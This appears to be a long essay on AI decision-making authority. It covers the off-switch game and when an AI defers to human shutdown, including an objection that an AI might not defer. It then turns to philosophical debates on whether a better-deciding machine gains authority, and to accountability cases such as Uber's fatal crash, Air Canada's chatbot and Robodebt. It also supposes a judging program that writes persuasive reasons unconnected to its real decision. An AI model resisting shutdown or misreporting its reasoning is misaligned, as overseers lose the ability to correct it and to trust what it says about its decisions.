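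### The off-switch game

In that model, the AI can find out which project the owner prefers. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what a machine should do when it is unsure what people want. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. Its designers built it to do whatever is best for that person. She knows how good the action would be for her, but she couldn't fully write down her preferences in advance, so the robot has only probabilities for how good it would be.

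Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot asks and she always answers correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she answers wrongly 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

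| What the robot does | 60% chance that the action is good | 95% chance that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Asks a person who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Asks a person who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by asking a person who is always right, and that it does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. That person stops the robot only when stopping is better for her, so a robot that aims to help her has no reason to disable its off switch.

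If the person can make mistakes, whether the robot should ask her depends on how uncertain it is. In the example, asking is best when the action has a 33% to 89% chance of being good. Above 89%, her mistakes do more harm than she prevents. The researchers also describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It should not offer the child an off switch, because it has reliable information about what it is supposed to do and the child doesn't.

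A flat error rate of 20% is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By their formula, someone who wrongly stops the +10 action 20% of the time would allow the −20 action only about 6% of the time. Using these error rates raises the upper limit only slightly, from 89% to 90%.

The accuracy of the robot's probabilities matters much more. If the robot believes the chance is 95% when it is really 60%, it will act at once and get −2 on average, instead of the 3.2 it would have averaged by asking. Programmers can't solve this simply by making every robot very unsure. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain will hand back so many decisions that it is too inefficient to be useful.

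The argument also requires the robot to treat the person's answer as useful information about what she wants. Neth (2025) objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer, either because it does not value learning or because, even if it does, it is not certain to learn people's actual preferences.

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, only the AI knows which version its code was written for, and neither can tell the other. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code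 fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

If the AI always asks permission, the best average score it and the person can get is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they get 1.75. So the AI should ask only when a mistake could be serious. Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone. No such simple rule exists when the person and the AI are both only partly informed, and giving the person more information can even make it best for the AI to defer to her less.

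The game fits a patient choosing her own treatment better than it fits a judge setting bail. The patient knows things about what she wants that a machine may not. The judge mostly decides about other people's liberty and safety, and she, like a program, can misjudge how much those matter to them.

### When a less accurate person should still decide

Suppose the action in the off-switch example now has an 85% chance of being good. A robot that acts at once is right 85% of the time, while the person is right only 80% of the time. Yet acting at once is worth 5.5 and asking her is worth 6.2, because every mistake the robot makes loses 20, while most of hers only miss a gain of 10. A less accurate person can therefore deserve the final word if she prevents enough of the machine's worst mistakes.

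This could also be a reason to give her only an advisory role. If she says no, the robot can use her answer to lower its estimate of the chance that the action is good from 85% to about 59%. Acting is then worth about −2.4, so a well-designed robot would stop even if she had no veto. If it had started at 95%, her "no" would lower the estimate only to 83%, and it would go ahead. As long as the robot's probabilities are right, she never needs a binding veto. But if it starts at 95% when the true chance is 60%, it will go ahead despite her "no", while a veto would prevent most of the damage. The case for giving her a veto, rather than only an advisory role, is strongest when nobody has properly tested whether the robot's probabilities are accurate.

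On results alone, a less accurate person should have the final word if one or more of these conditions does enough good to outweigh her extra mistakes:

- She can recognise serious failures in time to stop them, and will leave the machine alone otherwise.
- She knows something about the aims or the facts that the machine doesn't, and can't pass it on beforehand.
- The machine may be too confident, and its mistakes could be much more costly than hers.
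- Being in charge makes her work much harder, and her own aims are close to the right ones.
- Making the decision herself is a large part of its value.

A judge who overrides a bail program might meet the second condition when a defendant tells her something that isn't in his file. If she overrides it only because a case seems unusual, she probably meets none of the conditions. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one may meet several, even if a machine predicts the effects of each treatment far better than she can.

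These conditions apply to one kind of decision at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that the conditions for being willing to hand over every possible decision are much stricter. A person must trust the machine's beliefs completely, and its values must match her own perfectly or almost perfectly. So she could reasonably let a machine decide which drug to give her, how to drive her to the hospital and when to refill the prescription, and still refuse to let it decide everything.

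## Does deciding better give a right to decide?

A doctor who knows which treatment is best still needs her patient's permission to give it, even if he has every reason to agree. Some philosophers think the same is true of courts and governments, and that knowing what should be done doesn't give them the right to make people do it. Others think a decision-maker can earn that right by deciding well enough.

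### From knowing best to being in charge

John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument from competence to authority for human experts. Adapted to machines, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. For some kinds of decision, a machine finds the better ones more reliably than any available person.
3. Whoever finds the better decisions more reliably should have the authority to make them.
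4. So for those kinds of decision, the machine should have the authority.

Premise 1 is hard to reject completely. Someone who thinks that no legal decision is better than any other can't complain when a court jails an innocent man. Premise 2 is true of chess and of some predictions, but it is doubtful for many political questions. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that these questions are often too complex for anyone to have sufficiently robust expertise in them. A program may be good at predicting who will miss a court date without being good at judging how much liberty a city should give up for safety.

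The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he argues against premise 3. In *Democratic Authority* (2007) he calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to require other people to act. A doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide one.

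The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks economists often know better than voters, was not convinced. A majority also bosses people around, and he wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". This is a fair challenge, and Estlund can meet it only by showing that democracy has something expert rule lacks.

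### Acceptable to whom?

Estlund thinks expert rule lacks a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Suppose one religion is true, so that its followers know best how everyone should live. They still would have no right to rule people who reasonably but wrongly doubt it. In general, he holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A view can be qualified without being true, but crazy and vicious views are disqualified, so a racist can't block a law by insisting that his own race should rule.

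A bail program might predict better than judges do, and a woman from a heavily policed neighbourhood might still object that it learned from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. She may be wrong about this program, but she is neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's view the program's accuracy alone can't justify giving it power over her.

Much depends on which views are disqualified, and Estlund leaves the list open. Some people think that only a being with a soul may judge a human being, and no record of good decisions would change their minds. If their view is qualified, a machine's accuracy could never justify its authority over them. If it isn't, someone has to explain why an atheist's doubts can block rule by the pope but this belief can't block rule by a machine. Caplan's complaint that the requirement comes close to a circular defence of democracy has some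 force, because whoever writes the list largely decides the result.

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the objection doesn't block every form of rule by those who know best. The objection seems weakest where the expertise is narrow and easy to check. If two aircraft are about to collide, and a system tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend, it is hard to think of a sensible objection to obeying it.

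Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that the options can depend on who decides. Suppose a program always picks the best available sentence, but offenders cooperate less with a machine, so probation stops working and only prison is left. A judge who picks the second-best of several options might then do better than a program that picks the best of those it has left. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to doubt premise 3.

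Estlund thinks democratic laws have authority because democracy tends to make better decisions than chance, and better ones than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't think fairness alone can replace expertise, since flipping a coin gives everyone an equal chance but nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, within limits, because the trial was a reasonably good way to find the truth. If the jailer had a program that was right more often than juries, he still wouldn't have the right to use it to decide which cells to open.

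The argument still allows a machine to gain authority through an elected legislature, which could pass a law that lets a program set bail. The program's orders would then take their authority from the law, much as an unelected judge's orders do, and its accuracy would be a reason to pass the law. Estlund's theory seems to allow this if the law is acceptable to all qualified points of view. The woman from the heavily policed neighbourhood could still object, but she would have had a say in electing the legislature.

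### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz came much closer to accepting premise 3. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it. The main test is whether they would do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they followed its directives instead of their own judgement.

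Cyr's 2019 slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, apply the theory to AI in government and list two ideas that accompany this test. A directive should depend on reasons that already apply to the people who receive it. It also pre-empts those reasons, so people shouldn't weigh them again when deciding whether to obey. Cyr distinguishes this practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A program that only predicts missed court dates could have theoretical authority at most.

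Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a system that tells her how much insulin to take. On her own judgement she keeps her blood sugar in a healthy range on 70% of days. If she follows the system, she does so on 85%. The system passes Raz's test because it helps her stay healthy, which she already has reason to do. It has also taken her latest blood sugar reading into account, so if she lowered the dose because of that reading, she would be counting it twice. But if she is about to run a race and the system doesn't know, she has much less reason to follow its directive. A specialist with the same illness who manages 90% without help has no reason to submit to the system. On Raz's theory, a machine can have authority over only some people, and over only some of their decisions.

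Driving is similar, except that a driver's reasons include other people's safety. If a system brakes and steers more safely than he does, he would act on those reasons better by letting it brake and steer, but that doesn't give it the right to decide where he goes.

In bail decisions, the judge is the person who might defer to the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If that is right, and if the algorithm is designed for the same aims the law gives judges, then under Raz's test those judges should defer to it and the other 10% would remain free to override it.

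### When deciding for oneself matters more

Raz added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the decision right is more important than making it oneself. Suppose 60% of the marriages people arrange for themselves are happy, and 80% of those arranged by a matchmaking program would be. Many people would still reasonably want to choose their own husband or wife, because choosing is part of what makes the marriage valuable to them. Insulin doses do meet Raz's condition, since getting them right matters more than the satisfaction of working them out.

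The limit protects the person whose life the decision is about. It gives a judge little protection, because she has no right to experiment with a defendant's liberty. It may give more to a patient who has to choose between two treatments with very different effects on the rest of his life. Raz's theory doesn't specify exactly which decisions the limit covers, and people who value independence differently will disagree about that.

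Raz's theory also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani explains this as the ability to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy, and argues that the condition causes problems for the theory. The condition matters for machines. A patient can compare her blood sugar before and after she starts to use a system, but nobody can directly observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. A bail program might therefore pass Raz's main test without anyone being able to know it.

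Travis Quigley questions whether passing the test should make people set aside their own judgement at all. He argues that a habit of obeying, which people can break when something is clearly wrong, is likely to lead to better results than strict deference. Such a habit would suit the woman with diabetes, who could take the recommended dose every morning without thinking about it and still stop if the system told her to take ten times the usual amount.

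The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose criticism Peter discusses, makes a more basic objection. He thinks Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. If a friend gives you excellent advice about your pension, you would be foolish to ignore it, but you don't owe her obedience and she can't punish you for spending the money. Similarly, an insulin system may give the woman an excellent reason to take a dose without giving anyone the right to force it on her. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test also misses what makes democratic governments legitimate. The essay is right that the test is missing something if a government could pass it simply by governing well, even while ignoring every election.

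### The machine's authority or its operator's

Raz's main test doesn't require an authority to be a person, so a system might seem to have authority over people who do better by following its directives. Darwall's objection suggests that it doesn't, because having authority over someone seems to include being able to demand something of them and hold them to it. A traffic light can't do this. Drivers who stop at a red light are obeying the state that put it there.

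The traffic light comparison fits a learned system less well, because the system's operator may not know what it will order or why. But authority doesn't require such foresight. When Virginia settled a tied election by drawing a name from a bowl, the law made the result binding even though nobody chose the winner. The operator of a learned system could give it authority in the same way, by setting it up under a rule that people have reason to accept.

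For that reason, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what entitles the people who control an automated system to make decisions with it. They complain that researchers have written much less about this than about whether such systems are fair. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar extends the question to the algorithms that mediate people's dealings with one another, for example on online platforms. He argues that whoever controls these algorithms has a kind of governing power, and that philosophers need to rethink what could justify it. On this view, a company can't justify its power just by showing that its recommendations are good.

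So a machine can probably have authority only through its operator, such as a hospital or a court. The practical question is then whether the operator has a right to use it to make decisions.

### The threat of algocracy

Even an operator with that right may use a system that nobody understands. Danaher calls government organised around algorithms "algocracy". He doesn't mean that computers seize power for themselves. He means that algorithms collect and process the information behind public decisions, and so limit what people can do in the process. His argument is short:

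1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do so.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. This is more efficient than grouping similar goods together, but workers can no longer find anything without the algorithm's help. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make tax inspections or criminal trials just as hard to follow.

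Premise 1 needs to specify how much people must understand. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses, and that knowing its general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders, is not enough. By that standard, the type of program matters. Anyone who can add could check the simple score used in Dane County, but a defendant's lawyer could not do the same with a neural network that weighs thousands of facts. A court might therefore have to choose between a formula that people can question and a more accurate one that they can't.

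Danaher accepts that this is a trade-off. He doesn't recommend simply getting rid of algorithms, since they can improve public decisions and may sometimes be less biased than officials. He looks at ways to keep people involved and finds problems with each. Human review doesn't help if the reviewer can't understand the program, and if only specialists can, power passes to them. Giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the other algorithms has a similar problem, since most people would have to trust whoever built the assistant. In centaur chess, where a person and a chess engine play as a team, he says strong players could be worse partners because they second-guessed the engine too often. If people cooperate best with machines by deferring to them, citizens who work with algorithms this way might understand less about how they are governed.

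In the most important reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. If a defendant has a right to challenge the evidence against him, an opaque program may violate that right, but a program that decides when to salt the roads may be just as opaque without wronging anyone. This seems to improve on Danaher's argument, since it explains why understanding matters more in some cases than in others. It also depends more on what exactly people are owed, which some writers think includes a human decision-maker.

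### A right to a human decision

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a trial is distinctive because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Jeremy Waldron adds that the law respects people by treating them as having their own point of view. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, observe that if machines can't respond to reasons, a trial by machine is a contradiction in terms under Fuller's account.

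In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), John Tasioulas makes the related argument that how a decision is made can matter as well as what is decided. People mainly want a cancer diagnosis to be right, but with a criminal sentence it may also matter that the judge is a fellow human being who can take responsibility for it. The international lawyer Yuval Shany has gone further and proposed that international human rights law recognise a new right to a human decision. Unlike Weizenbaum's prohibition on computer judges, such a right would belong to the person being judged. That person could perhaps waive it, and might want to if they expected a fairer hearing from the machine.

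The American law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers several possible grounds for one, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and harm to third parties, and finds none of them sufficient. Human judges don't always listen or explain themselves, and Huq thinks their discretion has often been socially destructive. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His argument is strongest against anyone who compares an actual program with an ideal judge, and weaker against Tasioulas, whose point about a fellow human being holds even if the judge listens poorly.

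In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh argues that people should evaluate a decision-maker by its output, which for a judge is mainly written opinions that persuade others the decision was right. He proposes a test in which a program and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts rates them without knowing who wrote which. If the program did at least as well as the average judge, Volokh would accept it as competent to judge. He doesn't require it to be conscious or to reason as people do.

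This avoids having to decide how a machine's mind works, but it relies too much on persuasion. A program trained to please the panel might learn to write convincing reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. The result would also depend on who sat on the panel. Formalists, for example, would probably have rated GPT-4o's decision in the war crimes appeal more highly than legal realists would. Volokh could reply that people already appoint human judges on similar evidence. But Estlund would ask why the panel's approval should bind the person who goes to jail.

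### What people think is fair

Many objections to machine judges assume that ordinary people would find such judges unfair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in two online experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,710 participants read a story in which a man was denied a refund for a camera, refused bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. They described both the person and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

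| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People found the algorithm slightly less fair than a human judge. In the second experiment, participants thought an algorithm that gave John a hearing and clear reasons was about as fair as a judge who gave him neither, but less fair than a judge who gave him both.

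The researchers also asked what participants thought of the decision-maker. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. Whether John felt that he had been able to make his case accounted for only 2%, which is surprising if people mainly object that a machine can't listen. These results suggest that the gap might shrink as machines build up better track records. But this part of the analysis rests on assumptions that the researchers couldn't test, and participants only read about John's situation rather than experiencing it themselves.

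Explanations can help in other settings too. *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2026) looked at public decisions such as university admissions and daycare allocation, and found that people thought the procedure was fairer when it gave reasons specific to the individual.

The easiest way to close the fairness gap may be to add a human judge who does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 7,651 participants in all. Some participants read about a human judge who considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This removed the gap even when the judge barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely for white and for conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026)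 likewise found that people rated such mixed decisions much like decisions made by humans alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where a nominal human check makes a bad algorithm look legitimate.

In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for deciding how to redistribute money, but they still rated the decisions made by people more favourably.

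These experiments measure whether people accept a procedure, and Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating acceptance as legitimacy. People can accept a court that is unjust. Estlund's requirement depends on what qualified points of view could accept, so one reasonable objection can count for more than a large majority. The reaction to nominal oversight shows why the difference between acceptance and legitimacy matters. A judge who approves whatever the program recommends makes the procedure look fairer but gives the defendant nothing that Fuller or Tasioulas thinks he is owed.

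### What each theory would let a better machine decide

The theories differ more about bail than about medicine and driving. None of the original texts discusses all three cases in detail, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply for a machine that decides better than the people it would replace.

| View | A patient's treatment | Driving on public roads | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estlund | Yes, if the patient consents | Yes, under traffic laws that are themselves legitimate | Only if a generally acceptable procedure gives it the job |
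| Raz | Yes for a drug dose, but perhaps not for a choice that shapes the patient's life | Yes for steering and braking, no for the destination | Yes, in place of judges who do worse, if people can know that it does better |
| Danaher | Yes, since his argument concerns public decisions | Yes, but it shouldn't write the traffic laws | Only if people can understand and challenge it |
| Tasioulas | Yes for diagnosis | Probably | Probably not |
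| Huq | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is well calibrated and people can enforce that in court |
| Volokh | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes, if its opinions persuade as well as a judge's |

A patient can usually refuse treatment or go to another doctor, so a machine that treats him well needs little more than his agreement to make the decision. A defendant can't choose another court, which is why a better record is a weaker reason to let a machine decide his case, and why even Huq would let him challenge the machine.

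The disagreement would be sharpest over a machine that made a country's laws. If it governed well enough, then under Raz's main test it might have authority over many technical matters, such as safety standards for bridges. Even if every law it made were an improvement, Estlund would deny it authority as long as reasonable people could doubt that it knew best, and Danaher would deny it authority unless they could follow its reasoning and take part.

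## Who is accountable for a machine's decision?

People who argue about AI often share a photograph of an old training slide, supposedly from IBM in 1979. According to the slide, a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

Nobody has confirmed where the slide came from. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) believes that a Twitter user first shared the image in February 2017. The slide had reportedly turned up among a father's work papers, and the user later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times and couldn't find it. It could still be genuine, because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, but there is no good evidence that it was ever company policy.

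### The slide's missing premise

Even if the first sentence is true, the second doesn't follow from it without a further premise:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be the one who is accountable for it.
3. So a computer must never make a management decision.

Premise 2 often fails in organisations, where one person makes a decision and another party answers for it. If a hotel clerk wrongly turns away a guest who has a booking, the hotel owes the guest a refund, and the clerk usually owes her nothing. If a company's directors decide to close a factory, the company, not the directors, compensates the workers.

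A defender of the slide could reply that the clerk still answers to his manager, who can fire him, and that this is partly why the hotel trusts him with the front desk. A program has no job to lose, but the threat of dismissal is only one way to get careful decisions. The hotel can also test a program and replace it if it does badly.

The weaker premise that *somebody* must be accountable for every management decision is more plausible. Under that premise, the slide's conclusion holds only where no person or company can answer for what the computer decides. That is a good reason to settle who will answer before switching the computer on, but not to ban it.

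### What a machine could and couldn't do

Bovens defines an accountable actor as one that has to explain its conduct and may face consequences. These can be blame, punishment or having to pay for the harm. A machine is better suited to some of these than others.

| Part of accountability | What it requires | Could a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Giving the real reasons for a decision and answering questions about them | Partly. MYCIN could display the rules it had used, but a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its choice. |
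| Taking blame | Understanding what one should do and being able to act on it | Disputed, for the same reasons that people dispute whether machines decide at all |
| Taking punishment | Losing something one cares about because of what one did | Probably not, unless machines can suffer or care about their future |
| Compensating | Having money or insurance | Only if the law let machines own property |

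The idea that blame requires a certain capacity comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called it "capacity-responsibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists it alongside other senses of "responsibility". A faulty program may be causally responsible for a death but lack the capacity that blame requires.

Developers can retrain or delete a program that has done harm. This may protect the public, as prison does, but it is closer to repair than to punishment. It doesn't deter other programs, though it might deter their developers if it costs them enough.

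Compensation is the easiest part of accountability to arrange by law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. Someone would still have to supply the money. If a company put a million dollars in a robot's name and the robot then did ten million dollars in harm, the arrangement might mainly protect the company.

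Compensating people for harm also doesn't replace explaining how it happened. In 1994 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, recommended keeping accountability separate from liability to pay compensation. A company that quickly compensates each person it harms may never have to find out what went wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Since machines can't do all of this, people have to do the rest. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes no person can fairly do it:

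1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually can. If a lift falls because the operator ignored the manual, the operator is responsible, and if she followed the manual, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns from experience can act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
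4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so society would have to face the gap. But Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers did not choose the target and may have warned the army that it could make mistakes. The officer who sent it did not choose the target either, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer.

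Much depends on what "well enough" means in the first premise. A woman who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows enough to be responsible for the bite. Similarly, once Waymo's taxis had illegally passed several stopped school buses in Austin, the company could no longer say that the next case was unforeseeable. The gap is widest when a system causes a kind of harm that even a careful developer had no reason to expect, and it narrows as people learn how the system fails.

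### Replies to the gap

One reply is that somebody can agree in advance to answer for the machine. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough rank accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if she has no other causal link to it. Some offices already work roughly like this, as when a minister resigns over the mistake of an official she has never met.

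This would guarantee that someone has to explain the decision and can face consequences, but it doesn't obviously make that person blameworthy. Suppose a general tests a weapon thoroughly and has good evidence that it will kill fewer civilians than his soldiers would. If the weapon then bombs a school, he should have to answer for it, but it would be odd to think of him as having chosen to bomb a school.

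Another reply is that the law doesn't need to find anyone blameworthy. Under strict liability, which applies to many defective products, a manufacturer has to pay for the harm its product causes even if nobody was careless. Some makers of medical software have voluntarily accepted liability for its decisions.

Liability can also make a company more careful. Suppose its program decides 10,000 refund claims a year and gets 100 wrong, and each error costs the customer $500. Better testing would cost $20,000 a year and prevent half of the errors. If the company has to pay for every error, the testing saves it $25,000 and is worth buying. If only half of the wronged customers seek compensation, the testing saves only $12,500, so the company is better off leaving the program as it is. Strict liability therefore works well only where people can discover the mistake and seek compensation without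 much trouble.

Accountability also has to fall on the right party. Greg Sadler, who led an Australian expert review of AI law, argued in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that regulation should assign each risk to whoever can best manage it. A dentist who uses a chatbot to book appointments can't inspect or retrain the model behind it. If only the dentist is liable, the developer has little reason to improve the model.

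The third common reply is that the gap is not new. Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" in the 1990s. Groups of people write complex programs, often reusing code from other groups, and a programmer who makes a mistake is usually not the user whose action leads to the harm. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough for AI. People also accept some harms that are nobody's fault, such as rare side effects of a well-tested drug.

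These are fair points, but an old problem can still get worse. If millions of decisions move from people who can be blamed to machines that can't, a rare situation could become normal. Nissenbaum thought people should assume that someone is responsible for a malfunction unless careful investigation shows that it was nobody's fault, and that seems right for both old and new cases.

### The moral crumple zone

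Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that many people who are harmed want a guilty person punished, which strict liability doesn't give them. He feared that they would find scapegoats as a result. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described how such scapegoating can happen.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system and the company behind it.

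A possible example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's factory-installed emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of probation.

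Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly: staying alert for hours while a machine does nearly all the work. The students in the simulated flight who missed events that their computer also missed had a similar problem. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

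Any institution that keeps a person in charge mainly so that somebody is accountable risks blaming that person for decisions she couldn't properly review. If a judge has thirty seconds to approve each of a bail program's orders, the public can blame her for the orders, but her approval doesn't make them any better. Holding her accountable would be fair only if she had enough time to examine each order, information that could reveal a mistake, and the authority to change the result.

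### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims.

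In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

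The chatbot couldn't be accountable, but the tribunal readily held Air Canada accountable for what it wrote. The company told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so Moffatt got his money without learning why it had misled him. He had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Many customers would not have kept one, or would not have gone to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

### Robodebt

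In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a much simpler program did far more harm. Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals* describes how the government launched the scheme in 2016 to recover overpaid welfare benefits and wrongly claimed over half a million debts. The scheme relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's income evenly over a period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported that she was earning nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so the program would treat her as having earned that much in every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could correct the figure, the government would demand money back.

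The program did what officials had set it up to do, and anyone with a calculator could have found the flaw, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a royal commission reported on it in 2023. The government's official response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's verdict that it was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A summary from the same department adds that the commissioner found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, and that the bodies meant to check the government, such as the ombudsman's office, had been ineffective.

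The public therefore got a long, detailed explanation. The government also agreed to a settlement with the victims worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in repaid or cancelled debts, and in 2025 to a further A$475 million in compensation. This came from public funds, so it cost the responsible officials almost nothing.

Few individuals faced consequences. According to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, an official inquiry had found by June 2024 that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations. Possible sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. The royal commission had also referred six officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. One of its reasons, according to a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, was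 that it could make findings but not impose sanctions or grant remedies.

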